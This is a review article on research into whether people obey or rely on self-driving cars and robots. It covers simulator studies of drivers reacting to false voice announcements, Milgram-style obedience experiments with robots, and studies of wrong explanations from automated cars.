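# Do people obey self-driving cars? Simulator studies of compliance with automated agents

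## What does it mean to obey a self-driving car?

In studies of compliance with self-driving cars, a person sits in a simulated or staged automated car while an automated agent announces something or asks for something, and researchers record whether the person goes along with it. The agent is the voice, display or on-screen character through which the car informs, advises or instructs people. Most of these studies are small. Compliance matters because many automated cars still depend on a human to watch the road, or to take the wheel when the car cannot cope. That person can't catch the car's mistakes if they go along with everything it says, and is unlikely to be a good backup if they ignore it.

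*Do We Blindly Trust Self-Driving Cars?* (Andersen, Köslich and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple experiment at the University of Southern Denmark. A simulated car drives itself for just under two minutes while a synthetic voice explains what the car is doing and why. The explanations are accurate at the first junction and when a pedestrian crosses. The car then reaches a second junction where five other cars are visible on the screen, but for 27 of the 73 participants the voice reports none. The brake pedal is within reach, and the experimenters have told participants beforehand that they may take control at any point.

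If the participant leaves the brake alone, she has not necessarily obeyed the car. Nobody gave her an order, and she may not have believed the voice, or even heard it. We can't tell whether she obeyed without knowing what her task was and what the car's message called for.

### What the human is there to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, describes the human's job at each level. Up to Level 2, "you drive, you monitor", even when the system is both steering and braking. At Level 3, the system drives, and the human must be available to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the human has nothing to do ("you ride"). Level 2 is also called supervised automation, and Level 3 is also called conditional automation.

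SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a role as what a person is meant to do under the system's design, whatever they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road with the cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. People also may not know which role they have. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) looked at how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use SAE's levels of automation, and found a gap between the clarity the scheme provides and what its audience understands.

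Supervised automation is the common kind on the road in late 2026. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) remains a Level 2 system, and the person at the wheel is responsible throughout, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, noted that the company's fine print requires drivers to watch the road, including the 93-year-old in one of its advertisements. Conditional automation has become less available. In January Mercedes-Benz withdrew Drive Pilot, which Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, described as the only system of its kind for private cars in the United States. BMW then gave up a system that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated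 driving* (2026) attributed both decisions to high cost and few occasions for use. Volkswagen is testing a Level 3 car in China and aims to deliver in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Driverless taxis are an ordinary service in some places. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month.

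### Four things a car can ask for

Obeying the voice at the Danish junction meant believing what it said about the traffic. Obeying a car can also mean non-interference, i.e. leaving the wheel and pedals alone while the automation carries out a manoeuvre. The car usually signals this without words, by simply carrying on. Obeying a takeover request, the car's signal that the human must resume driving, means taking back the controls. In a supervised car, obeying means watching for the whole drive, whether or not anything happens.

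The same behaviour can be obedience in one of these senses and refusal in another. Sitting still is obedience when it means not interfering with the car, but refusal when the car has issued a takeover request. A person may also leave the brake alone while believing the car's voice is mistaken, because they think the driving software has better information than the software that produces the voice.

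Continued watching is an unusual form of obedience, because it is pointless unless the driver is prepared to intervene. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) warned the 24 people in their simulator that the automation was still in development and told them, "You need to intervene when it behaves unsafely." A participant who then braked, steered or switched the automation off without a request from the car could be overruling the car while obeying the experimenters.

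### Compliance and reliance

Obedience in the strict sense means doing what an authority orders, especially when one would rather not, as in Stanley Milgram's electric shock experiments. Partial obedience means following a machine's instructions only in some situations or only up to a point. Automated cars rarely give drivers orders they hate to follow, and for milder cases researchers have borrowed two terms from the study of alarms. Compliance means acting because the machine signals that action is needed, and reliance means taking no action because the machine gives no such signal.

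The distinction between complying and relying goes back to the psychologist Joachim Meyer. In his *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students used a warning indicator to help with a detection task that resembled controlling a production plant. They adjusted only partly to how good the warnings were, and were still responding to worthless ones at the end. To Meyer, the results suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions. His *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) developed the idea. One of its examples is a cockpit light that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who acts when the light comes on is complying, and one who does nothing about ice while the light stays off is relying.

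In principle, compliance and reliance should depend on different facts. How far to comply depends on how often there is real danger when the alarm sounds (its positive predictive value), and how far to rely depends on how often there is no danger when it is silent (its negative predictive value). In 2012 Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested whether people separate the two in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, a task similar to airport luggage screening. In some blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") appeared first. The experimenters varied the accuracy of one colour between 75% and 95% and held the other at 90%. Compliance with the red cue stayed about the same regardless of the green cue's accuracy, but reliance on the green cue was affected by the red cue's accuracy. When only 75% of the red cues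 were right, the students gave the green ones no weight, even though these were still 90% accurate.

With only fifteen students in each condition, the effect on reliance is stronger evidence than the lack of an effect on compliance. Searching for a digit is quite different from driving, so the effect may not carry over to cars. If it does, drivers whose cars give many false alarms will also stop assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. That might even be a good thing in a car that the driver is supposed to supervise.

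The students in this experiment would have done better if they had followed the cues blindly. On d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells a signal from its absence, following the better cues alone would have given a score of 3.03. The students who had those cues scored 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second, because they looked for themselves and gave the machine too little weight. Trusting a machine less than its performance warrants can therefore lead to worse results, as can overtrust, which is trusting it more than its performance warrants.

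### When following the machine is a mistake

An alarm can turn out in four ways. This table uses invented numbers for a car that passes 1,000 junctions. At 50 of them, another vehicle is on course to hit it.

| | Danger (50 junctions) | No danger (950 junctions) |
|---|---|---|
| Car warns | Hit: 45 | False alarm: 95 |
| Car announces "clear" | Miss: 5 | Correct rejection: 855 |

This car warns of nine in ten dangers and raises a false alarm at one in ten safe junctions. Because danger is rare, most of its warnings are still false: 45 of 140 are right, a positive predictive value of 32%. When it announces that the way is clear, it is right 855 times out of 860, or 99.4%.

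Suppose a driver never brakes when the car announces that a junction is clear, and at 5 of 860 such junctions she is heading for a collision. In three of the five, the other vehicle is in plain view. In the other two, a parked lorry hides it until too late. Despite the terrible outcome, she makes no mistake in the lorry cases, because she can see no reason to doubt an announcement that is right 99.4% of the time, and a driver who braked at every such junction would brake unnecessarily 855 times. Following the car is a mistake in the three cases where she can see the other vehicle. The 99.4% does not excuse her, because it is an average over all the junctions the car announces as clear, nearly all of which also look clear, and a junction where she can see a vehicle coming is not typical of them.

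Following a machine is a mistake only when the machine is wrong and the person could have known it. What she could have known depends on her job. If she is reading a message on her phone when another vehicle comes into view at a junction, she has made a mistake under supervised automation, because she was supposed to watch the road. Under conditional automation she is not at fault, because the design allows her to look away until the car alerts her to take over.

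What about the warnings, two thirds of which are false? It may still be right to brake at every one where the driver cannot see for herself. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, offer a way to score such choices by what the driver could expect, without waiting to see how things turn out. They had 315 people in China rate, on a 21-point scale, what a driver stands to gain or lose in safety and time by a given response to a car's suggestion. If *p* is the probability that the car is right, the value of a choice is

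*p* × (its value if the car is right) + (1 − *p*) × (its value if the car is wrong).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that braking is worth +8 if the danger is real and −2 if it is not, while driving on is worth −10 and +1. At *p* = 0.32, braking is worth about +1.2 and driving on about −2.5. The two are equal at *p* = 1/7, so with these values a driver should obey even a warning that is wrong almost six times out of seven. A count of how often people do what the car suggests is therefore a poor measure of how well they decide. An experimenter also needs to know, for each occasion, whether the car was right and what the participant could see.

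### How researchers run the experiments

The main reason to use a simulator, however realistic it is, is that the experimenter decides when the machine is wrong and what the participant can see at that moment. The simplest kind has a fixed base, with a seat, a steering wheel and a picture of the road. George and colleagues used one with a virtual reality headset and a motorised wheel that let participants feel the automation steering. The car kept to 50 km/h and the pedals did nothing, so participants could only steer. In each of eight automated drives, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning and would hit the rider unless the participant steered away.

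A moving-base simulator adds the feel of braking and cornering. For *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (2017), Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 people in a real car cab inside a 24-foot dome at the University of Iowa. The dome slides and turns as the simulated car moves. Participants answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove, and a $15 bonus for a high score, which everyone received, gave them a reason to look away from the road. Takeover requests came 5, 10 or 30 seconds before the event that required them to drive.

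Other teams use real vehicles. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments with prototype automated cars on test tracks. Researchers without an automated car can run a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly controls the car. Delta, the news outlet of Delft University of Technology, described one in which a fake driver sat behind the wheel while the passenger steered with a joystick, and 26 students took part as pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief* covers a Stanford version in which the subjects ride in the car and have to believe that it is driving itself.

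The designs also differ in how often each participant experiences a failure. Andersen and colleagues gave each participant a single version of the ride, so a false announcement came as a surprise, but they had to compare small groups of different people. George and colleagues had every participant drive in every condition. This produces more data from 24 people, but by the third or fourth motorcyclist the participants were almost certainly suspicious.

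The crudest measure in these studies is whether the participant brakes or steers at all. Blanco and colleagues timed the reaction to an alert separately from the return to manual control. Schwarz and colleagues also tracked how long the steering took to settle, since a driver with her hands on the wheel may not yet be in control of the car. Eye trackers record gaze, for instance the share of the last 17 seconds that a driver spent looking at the road ahead. Questionnaires cover trust and responsibility, sometimes indirectly. The Iowa team asked people 18 times how comfortable they felt, as a rough proxy for how much they trusted the car.

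None of the behavioural measures shows why participants acted as they did. A participant who does not brake at the Danish junction may have believed the voice, missed what it said, or noticed the error and decided that the car would manage anyway. The pedal data look the same in all three cases, so Andersen and colleagues interviewed the participants after the ride to ask about their reasons.

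## Do people obey machines that give orders?

No published experiment appears to have had a simulated self-driving car give the person inside a series of increasingly unreasonable orders. The closest match is the last of four studies that Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran for a doctorate at Georgia Tech, in which participants in a self-driving car simulation dealt with a voice agent that was either humanlike or robotic. *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents* (Scott-Sharoni, 2025) found that compliance depended on the type of agent, its driving style and the driving scenario. Participants consistently preferred the humanlike agent but did not consistently obey either one, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025). A Stanford dissertation, *Human-computer conflicts in partially-automated driving*, used a full-vehicle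 simulator to study moral conflicts between driver and computer in which neither side is objectively correct.

The evidence on outright orders comes from experiments with robots and virtual agents rather than self-driving cars. Most of these experiments borrow from Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience.

### Milgram's experiment and its variations

In the version that Milgram published in 1963, 40 men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of learning. Each man played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" in another room and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time. The learner was working for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. The only real shock was a 45-volt sample that the teacher received beforehand, to persuade him that the machine worked. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the room gave him a fixed series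 of prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

Milgram described the study to 14 psychology students and asked how many people would go up to 450 volts. Their average guess was 1.2% and the highest was 3%, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which uses the experiment as a lesson on the power of authority. In the study, 26 of the 40 men (65%) went up to 450 volts.

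Obedience varied greatly across the many other versions of the experiment that Milgram ran, although the 65% is often quoted as if it were a fact about human nature. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about one person in five went to the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going to the maximum voltage, and 43.6% of the 740 people in them did so. Obedience depended on how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far he was from the teacher, and pressure from other people to disobey. It also depended on how close together the teacher and learner were, how well they knew each other, and how directly the teacher harmed the learner.

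The 740 people were spread over only 21 set-ups, and the researchers coded 14 properties of each set-up. Several properties must often have changed together, so it is hard to tell which ones affected obedience. The list of eight influences is therefore less certain than the general finding that the set-up matters a great deal. Because it matters so much, the percentage of people who obeyed a robot means little unless we know how many obeyed a human in the same set-up.

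### Robots in charge of a dull task

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) compared obedience to a human and a robot at the University of Manitoba, using a boring task instead of electric shocks. Twenty-seven people renamed computer files by hand, in batches that grew from ten files to thousands. If they tried to stop, a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot gave them a series of prods to continue. Twelve of the 14 people supervised by the human lasted the full 80 minutes, compared with 6 of the 13 supervised by the robot.

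The gap is wide, but the groups are so small that if just one of the twelve had given up, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The participants' protests are consistent with the gap, though. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work on compliance with robots that they protested significantly more to the robot than to the human.

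The Manitoba group followed this up with experiments that compared the robot with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots in other bodies. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports that about half of the participants carried on under a robot even after saying they wanted to stop. This is better evidence of obedience in the strict sense than an overall completion rate, which also counts people who don't mind renaming files and would rather carry on than make a fuss.

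Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland published a similar comparison in 2025. In their study, 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human, a much smaller gap than in Manitoba. The people under the robot also worked more slowly and got through fewer files. A study that recorded only whether people stayed to the end would not have shown this difference, because people can stay and do very little. Similarly, a driver in a supervised car may keep a hand on the wheel as the car requires but pay no attention to the road.

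### Shocks and embarrassment

The Polish shock experiments found no such gap. In 2023 the SWPS researchers put a humanoid robot in the role of Milgram's experimenter, and 90% of the participants pressed every switch, the same share as under a human. That figure is typical for this version of the experiment. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) found that 36 of 40 people in the standard condition, also 90%, went to the end.

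But these experiments end at the tenth switch, at 150 volts, which is a third of the way up Milgram's scale. Researchers stop there for the sake of the participants. The early switches are also a fair guide to the later ones, because most of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts carried on to 450. However, those participants were obeying a human. People might stop obeying a robot sooner, for instance at 250 volts, and the short version could not detect it. With 90% obeying the human, there is also little room for the robot to do better, and a small shortfall would be hard to see. The result is good evidence that a robot can get most people to start giving shocks, but it is still unknown whether a robot could keep them going as long as a human can.

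Other researchers have tested embarrassing orders. In 2017 Isabelle Menne found that people would carry them out when a robot gave them. A team in Saarbrücken then used a virtual agent instead of a robot. Either the agent or a human led 60 women through 18 tasks, some of them stressful or shameful, and the women obeyed the agent about as much as they obeyed the human.

Embarrassment usually depends on someone watching, and a person may feel less of it in front of an animated character than in front of a stranger. If so, an embarrassing command is easier to obey when it comes from a machine, and equal obedience might conceal a difference in authority. A boring task such as renaming files avoids this problem because it is just as dull whoever gives the order. This might be part of the reason people obeyed the human more in Manitoba and in the Polish file study, but not in Saarbrücken.

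People did not obey the machine clearly more than the human in any of these comparisons. They obeyed the two about equally when the orders came quickly and most people obeyed whoever gave them, but they obeyed the machine less when the work dragged on and stopping was easy.

### Why do they do it?

Milgram's own explanation was that people facing an authority enter an "agentic state". They stop regarding themselves as responsible for what they do, attend only to what the authority wants and become insensitive to the victim. It isn't obvious how this would work with a robot, since nobody can sue a robot or hold it to account. The 90% who obeyed one in 2023 must have regarded either the robot or somebody else as responsible.

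The theory also has trouble explaining obedience to human authorities. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) took 40 people through a simulated version of Milgram's experiment and compared them with 20 controls who did not go through it. The participants put extra emphasis on the correct answer when they read out the options, apparently to help the learner avoid a shock. People insensitive to the victim would not have done this. Grzyb and Dolinski expected obedience to fall if participants really taught the student something before testing him, and their results partly confirmed this. It is hard to see why teaching him first would matter to someone who attends only to the authority.

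A rival account, which Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher call engaged followership, holds that people continue because they believe in the study's purpose. In *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015), 14 professional actors developed characters and then took part in restagings of five of Milgram's conditions without knowing what was coming. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. Nearly all of them refused to go on once the experimenter said that they had no other choice, which is the only prod that is plainly an order. Fourteen actors in character are an unusual sample, however, and identification was measured in interviews afterwards. It may partly result from how far each person went, since a participant who has just given the maximum shock has good reason to tell an interviewer that the science was worthwhile.

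If engaged followership is right, much apparent obedience is cooperation, and it should break down when the authority starts to command. The Manitoba results partly fit this. "We need more data" appeals to the purpose of the research, and half of the participants responded to it. But it is hard to believe that anyone felt strongly about renaming files. There is also evidence that pressure can work. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention* cites a finding that people comply more with a robot that uses coercive language than with one that offers a reward.

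By contrast, the Computers are Social Actors theory holds that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it, so they obey a robot for the same reasons they would obey a person. The theory predicts the equal results found in Saarbrücken and in the Polish shock study. A simple version of it also implies that people should obey a more humanlike machine more, but the evidence for this is weak. According to the same review, people complied more often with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more humanlike, but four other studies varied a robot's human likeness and found no significant influence on compliance.

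Scott-Sharoni's experiments had the opposite result. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw the agent's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answer. In the second, they considered moral questions, such as what to do about a restaurant bill that is too low. The robotic voice again had more influence, even though people liked the humanlike one better. The third was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can cooperate or betray the other. Participants punished the humanlike agent when it did not cooperate, even when this lowered their own score, but did not punish the robotic one.

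Scott-Sharoni's explanation combines social rules with automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. In this account, people expect more of a humanlike voice and judge it harshly when it disappoints them. This explanation fits all the results, but it is an interpretation made after the four studies and still needs its own test. Changing an answer to a trivia question is also very different from following an order, because the participants had no reason to resist the agent unless they thought it was wrong.

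### The people behind the machine

The participants may have been obeying the researchers rather than the robot. A participant can reasonably assume that the instructions of a robot in a university laboratory are what the researchers want. If so, the robot's appearance and whether it acts on its own should make little difference. Consistent with this, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, detected no effect of the robot's body or its perceived autonomy on obedience, and suggested that its perceived authority status might matter more.

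This null result alone doesn't settle much. But it fits poorly with the idea that people respond to the robot as a social being in its own right, because a robot controlled by someone else should then feel different from one acting independently.

Studies also disagree about how much a machine's authority matters. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention* describes one experiment in which participants were more likely to comply with a robot they perceived as having greater authority than the experimenter, and another in which they complied more with a robot that had no authority. *A Matter of Height* (2025), a study of a robotic object that could change between tall and short, reports earlier evidence that people comply more with robots presented as peers than with robots presented as supervisors. These findings may be compatible. A request from a peer is a request for help, and people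 often like to help. A supervisor's status may matter more when people would otherwise refuse the task.

To separate the machine's authority from the researchers', an experiment has to make the two disagree. In most obedience studies they agree, because the robot officially represents the researchers. The motorcyclist experiment by George and colleagues comes closer to separating them, because participants could not both intervene, as the experimenters had asked, and let the car carry on. Robots that lead people the wrong way out of a burning building also make authority conflict with common sense. In a study led by the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five people followed such a robot into danger, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*.

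These explanations can all be true to some degree, because participants may have different reasons for obeying, but they lead to different expectations about cars. If people obey because of the researchers, a driver alone on a motorway should be less obedient than the same driver in a simulator. If people obey because they treat the machine as a person, the agent's voice and manner should matter as much at home as in the laboratory. Engaged followership implies that drivers will cooperate more if they understand and share the purpose of the car's request.

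### How an order from a car differs

Some of the conditions that Haslam, Loughnan and Perry linked to obedience are easy to find in a car. The voice comes from a few feet away and gives the same instruction in the same tone every time. Most drivers would accept that a car's maker has some legitimate say in how to use it. A driver who is alone has no companion to encourage disobedience, and the people she might hurt are strangers outside the car.

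Real cars don't escalate their instructions gradually, as Milgram's experiment did. At each step towards 450 volts, his participants had to decide only whether to give a stranger a shock 15 volts stronger than the last, and anyone who stopped had to explain to himself why the previous shock had been acceptable. A car would have to begin with a harmless instruction, such as to close a window, and work up to one that the driver ought to refuse, such as to take her hands off the wheel in heavy traffic. Real cars' instructions are usually unrelated to each other, so a driver who ignores one today is not going back on anything she did yesterday.

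Orders in a car also tend to be in the driver's own interest. The teachers in Milgram's experiments and the file renamers had nothing to gain by continuing, whereas a driver who ignores a takeover request may be killed. People might even welcome a commanding tone in a car. In a desktop study, 18 people rated different wordings a voice assistant could use to transfer control, and they gave the commanding, formal wording higher marks on most of the desirable qualities. Because the orders normally serve the driver, a refusal is more likely to come from doubt about whether the car is right than from a moral objection.

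A driver can often resolve that doubt by looking out of the windscreen to check whether the junction is clear. A participant in a shock experiment can't see through the wall, and has only the experimenter's assurance that the shocks cause no lasting damage. But the driver may have very little time to look. Takeover requests in the Iowa simulator came as little as five seconds before the event, while the Manitoba participants had 80 minutes in which to argue or change their minds. An experiment on a slow, tedious task can show how long people put up with a machine's instructions, but it is weak evidence of what they do when they have only a few seconds to act and no time to protest.

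A driver has also spent longer with her car than any participant spent with a robot. She may have heard the same voice every day for two years and learned that its lane warnings are useless but its collision warnings are worth heeding. Participants had no such history with the laboratory robots and had to judge them by their appearance, their manner and the institution they were in. With experience, a driver's obedience should depend less on such cues and more on how often the car has been right. That may not happen, though, since Meyer's students were still responding to worthless warnings at the end of his experiment.

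The biggest difference is who takes responsibility. When one of Milgram's teachers asked who would be responsible for any harm to the learner, the experimenter said that he would be. The driver of a supervised car is told that she is responsible. If people obey because they have given up responsibility, drivers should obey a supervised car less than participants obey a laboratory robot, provided that the drivers have understood their role. A passenger in a driverless taxi has handed over responsibility for the driving, and has no brake pedal to overrule the car with.

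## Do drivers act when the car tells them something false?

Drivers get few orders from their cars but many statements, some of them false. A driver may go along with a false statement just by not braking. Alarm researchers call this reliance rather than compliance.

The University of Southern Denmark experiment directly tested whether drivers act on false information from the car, although it dates from 2017 and its groups were small. Andersen and colleagues gave all 73 participants the same drive and varied only the voice. For 15 people the car was silent throughout. For the others the commentary differed only at the last junction, where the voice correctly announced five cars to 15 people, falsely announced two to 16, and falsely announced none to 27.

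### Who braked at the junction?

The groups are so small that each published percentage can match only one number of people. The chart gives 54.33% for the silent car, but no number of people out of 15 produces that figure, so it is presumably a misprint for 53.33% (8 of 15).

| Voice at the last junction | People | Braked | Noticed the error and braked | Noticed the error and did nothing | Did not notice the error |
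|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 15 | 8 (53%) | – | – | – |
| "Five cars" (true) | 15 | 3 (20%) | – | – | – |
| "Two cars" (false) | 16 | 2 (12.5%) | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| "No cars" (false) | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 | 2 | 9 |

Of the 43 people who heard a false number, 18 missed the mistake, 7 noticed it and let the car carry on, and 18 noticed it and braked. The paper's title asks whether we blindly trust self-driving cars, but only the seven who noticed the mistake and didn't brake clearly trusted the car over what they could see. Those who missed it didn't know there was anything to overrule. Several of them had stopped listening closely because the car had performed so well until then. One participant told the interviewer, "I trust technology, but didn't hear what the car said."

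Among people who noticed the mistake, 16 of 18 braked when the voice announced no cars, but only 2 of 7 did when it announced two. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.007). People also noticed the mistake more often when the voice announced no cars (67% against 44%), but that gap could easily be chance. The size of the error therefore seems to have mainly affected what people did after noticing it. However, these comparisons rely on interviews after the ride, when people who had braked had a good reason to say they had noticed something wrong. Still, four of the 20 who braked in the "no cars" group did not report noticing the error.

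More than half of the silent group also braked at the last junction, although the car had told them nothing false. None of them had braked at the first junction, and only two had braked for the pedestrian, probably because the car visibly slowed down both times. It did not slow down at the last junction. The other five cars were also self-driving, and all six could coordinate and pass one another at speed, but nothing in the silent drive indicated this. To many participants it must have looked as if the car was driving straight into traffic.

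Compared with silence, the true announcement of five cars apparently reassured people, though the difference in braking falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. People braked just as little after the false announcement of two cars. The announcement of "no cars" did not produce reliably more braking than silence (20 of 27 against 8 of 15). It may have failed to reassure people about a manoeuvre that already looked dangerous, rather than alarmed them.

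### Was it a mistake to do nothing?

Andersen and colleagues concluded that people trust the car "even when they should not", and that those who noticed the "no cars" error and braked had acted correctly. But the car drove correctly in every version and would have crossed the junction safely if nobody had braked. The researchers note that in the silent version, a sudden stop in the middle of the junction would probably have been dangerous. It would probably also have been dangerous when the voice announced no cars.

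Whether a participant should have braked depends on whether the voice was reporting what the driving software had detected. If it was, "no cars" meant that the software had missed five vehicles whose path the car was about to cross, and the participant should have braked before the car entered the junction. If the voice was a separate system, the error may have been only in the voice. One participant explained, "I trust the programming more than the voice", which is a sensible reason if the participant had grounds to think the two were separate. "It's a machine, it must know best" is a much worse reason, because the machine had just made a mistake.

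"Two cars" may also not have sounded false to the drivers. The number referred to the self-driving cars that the car had registered, and the traffic at the first junction had included both self-driving and human-driven cars. Someone who heard "two" at the last junction could have concluded that the other three cars had human drivers. How natural that conclusion was depends on the exact wording of the announcement, which the paper does not quote.

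The sample was unusual. Of the 73 participants, 64 were students, 58 were men and 58 had experience with programming or robotics. People who write software may be more likely than most to think of the voice and the driving as separate programs that can fail independently. The participants were also in no real danger, and the error came less than two minutes into the ride, while their attention was fresh. Andersen and colleagues thought it very unrealistic to expect the same people to notice such an error after a long drive.

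### Confirming hazards that aren't there

The Danish participants could ignore the voice, but in 2021 *Watch For Failing Objects* described an experiment in which people had to judge a self-driving car's statements. The car labelled objects on the road as hazards, and participants had to confirm each label or reject it as a mistake in real time. The experimenters set the car to be right less than half of the time. Participants confirmed most of the correct labels, but they also confirmed many wrong ones, even though they had full information about what was there.

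A high hit rate means little on its own, because a person who confirms every label gets all the correct ones right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 labels are correct, and that a participant confirms 36 of these and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Her hit rate is 90%, but she has made 66 correct decisions, only six more than if she had rejected every label without looking at the road.

However, some bias towards confirming hazards is reasonable on a real road, just as it can be right to brake for a warning that is usually false. The Danish voice had the opposite fault of leaving out vehicles that were there. Someone who is too willing to accept a hazard that isn't there might be much less willing to accept a false all-clear.

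In the experiment, frustration and mental and physical demands also directly affected how well people performed and how far they complied, as did their faith in technology companies and in other people's cooperativeness. The effects of frustration and demands complicate any plan to have drivers check what the car tells them, because checking is work, and a driver who does it for hours will sometimes be tired and frustrated.

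### Wrong explanations of good driving

More recent studies have made the car's explanations wrong while keeping the driving good. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States short online videos of a simulated car handling situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each video had three versions with identical driving. In the accurate version, the car might announce that it was braking for a pedestrian. In the second, it correctly announced that it was braking but gave a cyclist as the reason. In the third, it got both the action and the reason wrong, announcing that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

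| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | Would rather rely on the car than drive |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.2 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.7 | 24% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.8 | 16% |

Surprisingly, confidence in the driving fell even though the driving was lawful and exactly the same each time. On the whole, these people did not trust the programming more than the voice, and they treated a bad explanation as evidence of bad driving. This may be rational. If the car's cameras confuse a pedestrian with a cyclist, they may also miss a pedestrian entirely, and a passenger has few other ways of learning how well the cameras work.

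The result is hard to compare with the Danish one, though. Nobody had a brake pedal, so the percentages are stated preferences, and even with accurate explanations most people would rather have driven themselves. The participants also saw every scene three times with different explanations, which makes the errors stand out, whereas the Danish participants each had a single ride. Kaufman and colleagues argue that ordinary people can spot a car's mistakes more easily than those in a medical diagnosis, because anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. This is true of people who are paying attention, but in Denmark 18 of 43 people missed an error about cars directly in front of them.

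*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic ride. Its 39 participants sat in a driving seat, wore a virtual reality headset and took three rides of about four minutes each around a simulated city. On one ride the car gave detailed spoken explanations, of which 1 in 22 was wrong. On another, 12 of 24 were wrong. A typical mistake was to call a pedestrian a cyclist, and none of the mistakes affected the driving. On the remaining ride the explanations were too vague to be proved wrong, such as calling a red light a "traffic sign" and a bicycle or a van a "vehicle".

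Participants could not take over, but they could press a button whenever an explanation or a driving decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 1.6 times during the ride with one mistake and 4.9 times during the ride with twelve. Even if every press was a response to a wrong explanation, they did not press it for more than half of the twelve. Their anxiety rose from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Their urge to take control rose less, from 3.3 to 3.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One participant described some anxiety and an inclination to take the controls, but added, "I felt safe in the vehicle".

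Another participant felt unable to look at the scenery because the false explanations meant having to check that the car was making the right decisions. Omeiza and colleagues treat this anxiety as a drawback, which makes sense for passengers with no driving to do. In a supervised car it might be an advantage, because hearing a wrong explanation gives the driver a reason to watch the road. The vague explanations gave no such reason, and people felt about as safe and calm with them as with detailed explanations that were nearly all correct. A car could therefore keep its passengers comfortable by being vague, no matter how badly it was perceiving the road.

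### Cars that explain themselves with language models

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote or edited the false statements. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can produce fluent but false explanations that nobody planned. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), drivers spent 15 minutes in a simulator with an agent that used ChatGPT. The agent had a limited ability to recognise the things they asked about as they drove past, and the researchers suspected that this frustrated or disappointed some of them.

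Most recent experiments measure whether people like or trust the explanations. In *What's Happening* (2025), language-model explanations of a car's actions raised trust by over 8% on average across ordinary driving, low visibility and emergency braking. *UniDrive* (2026) reports that 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 strongly preferred its richer explanations of road hazards to those of other models. Neither result shows that the explanations help people decide when to step in. People might also trust a convincing false explanation, and might well prefer it to a clumsy true one.

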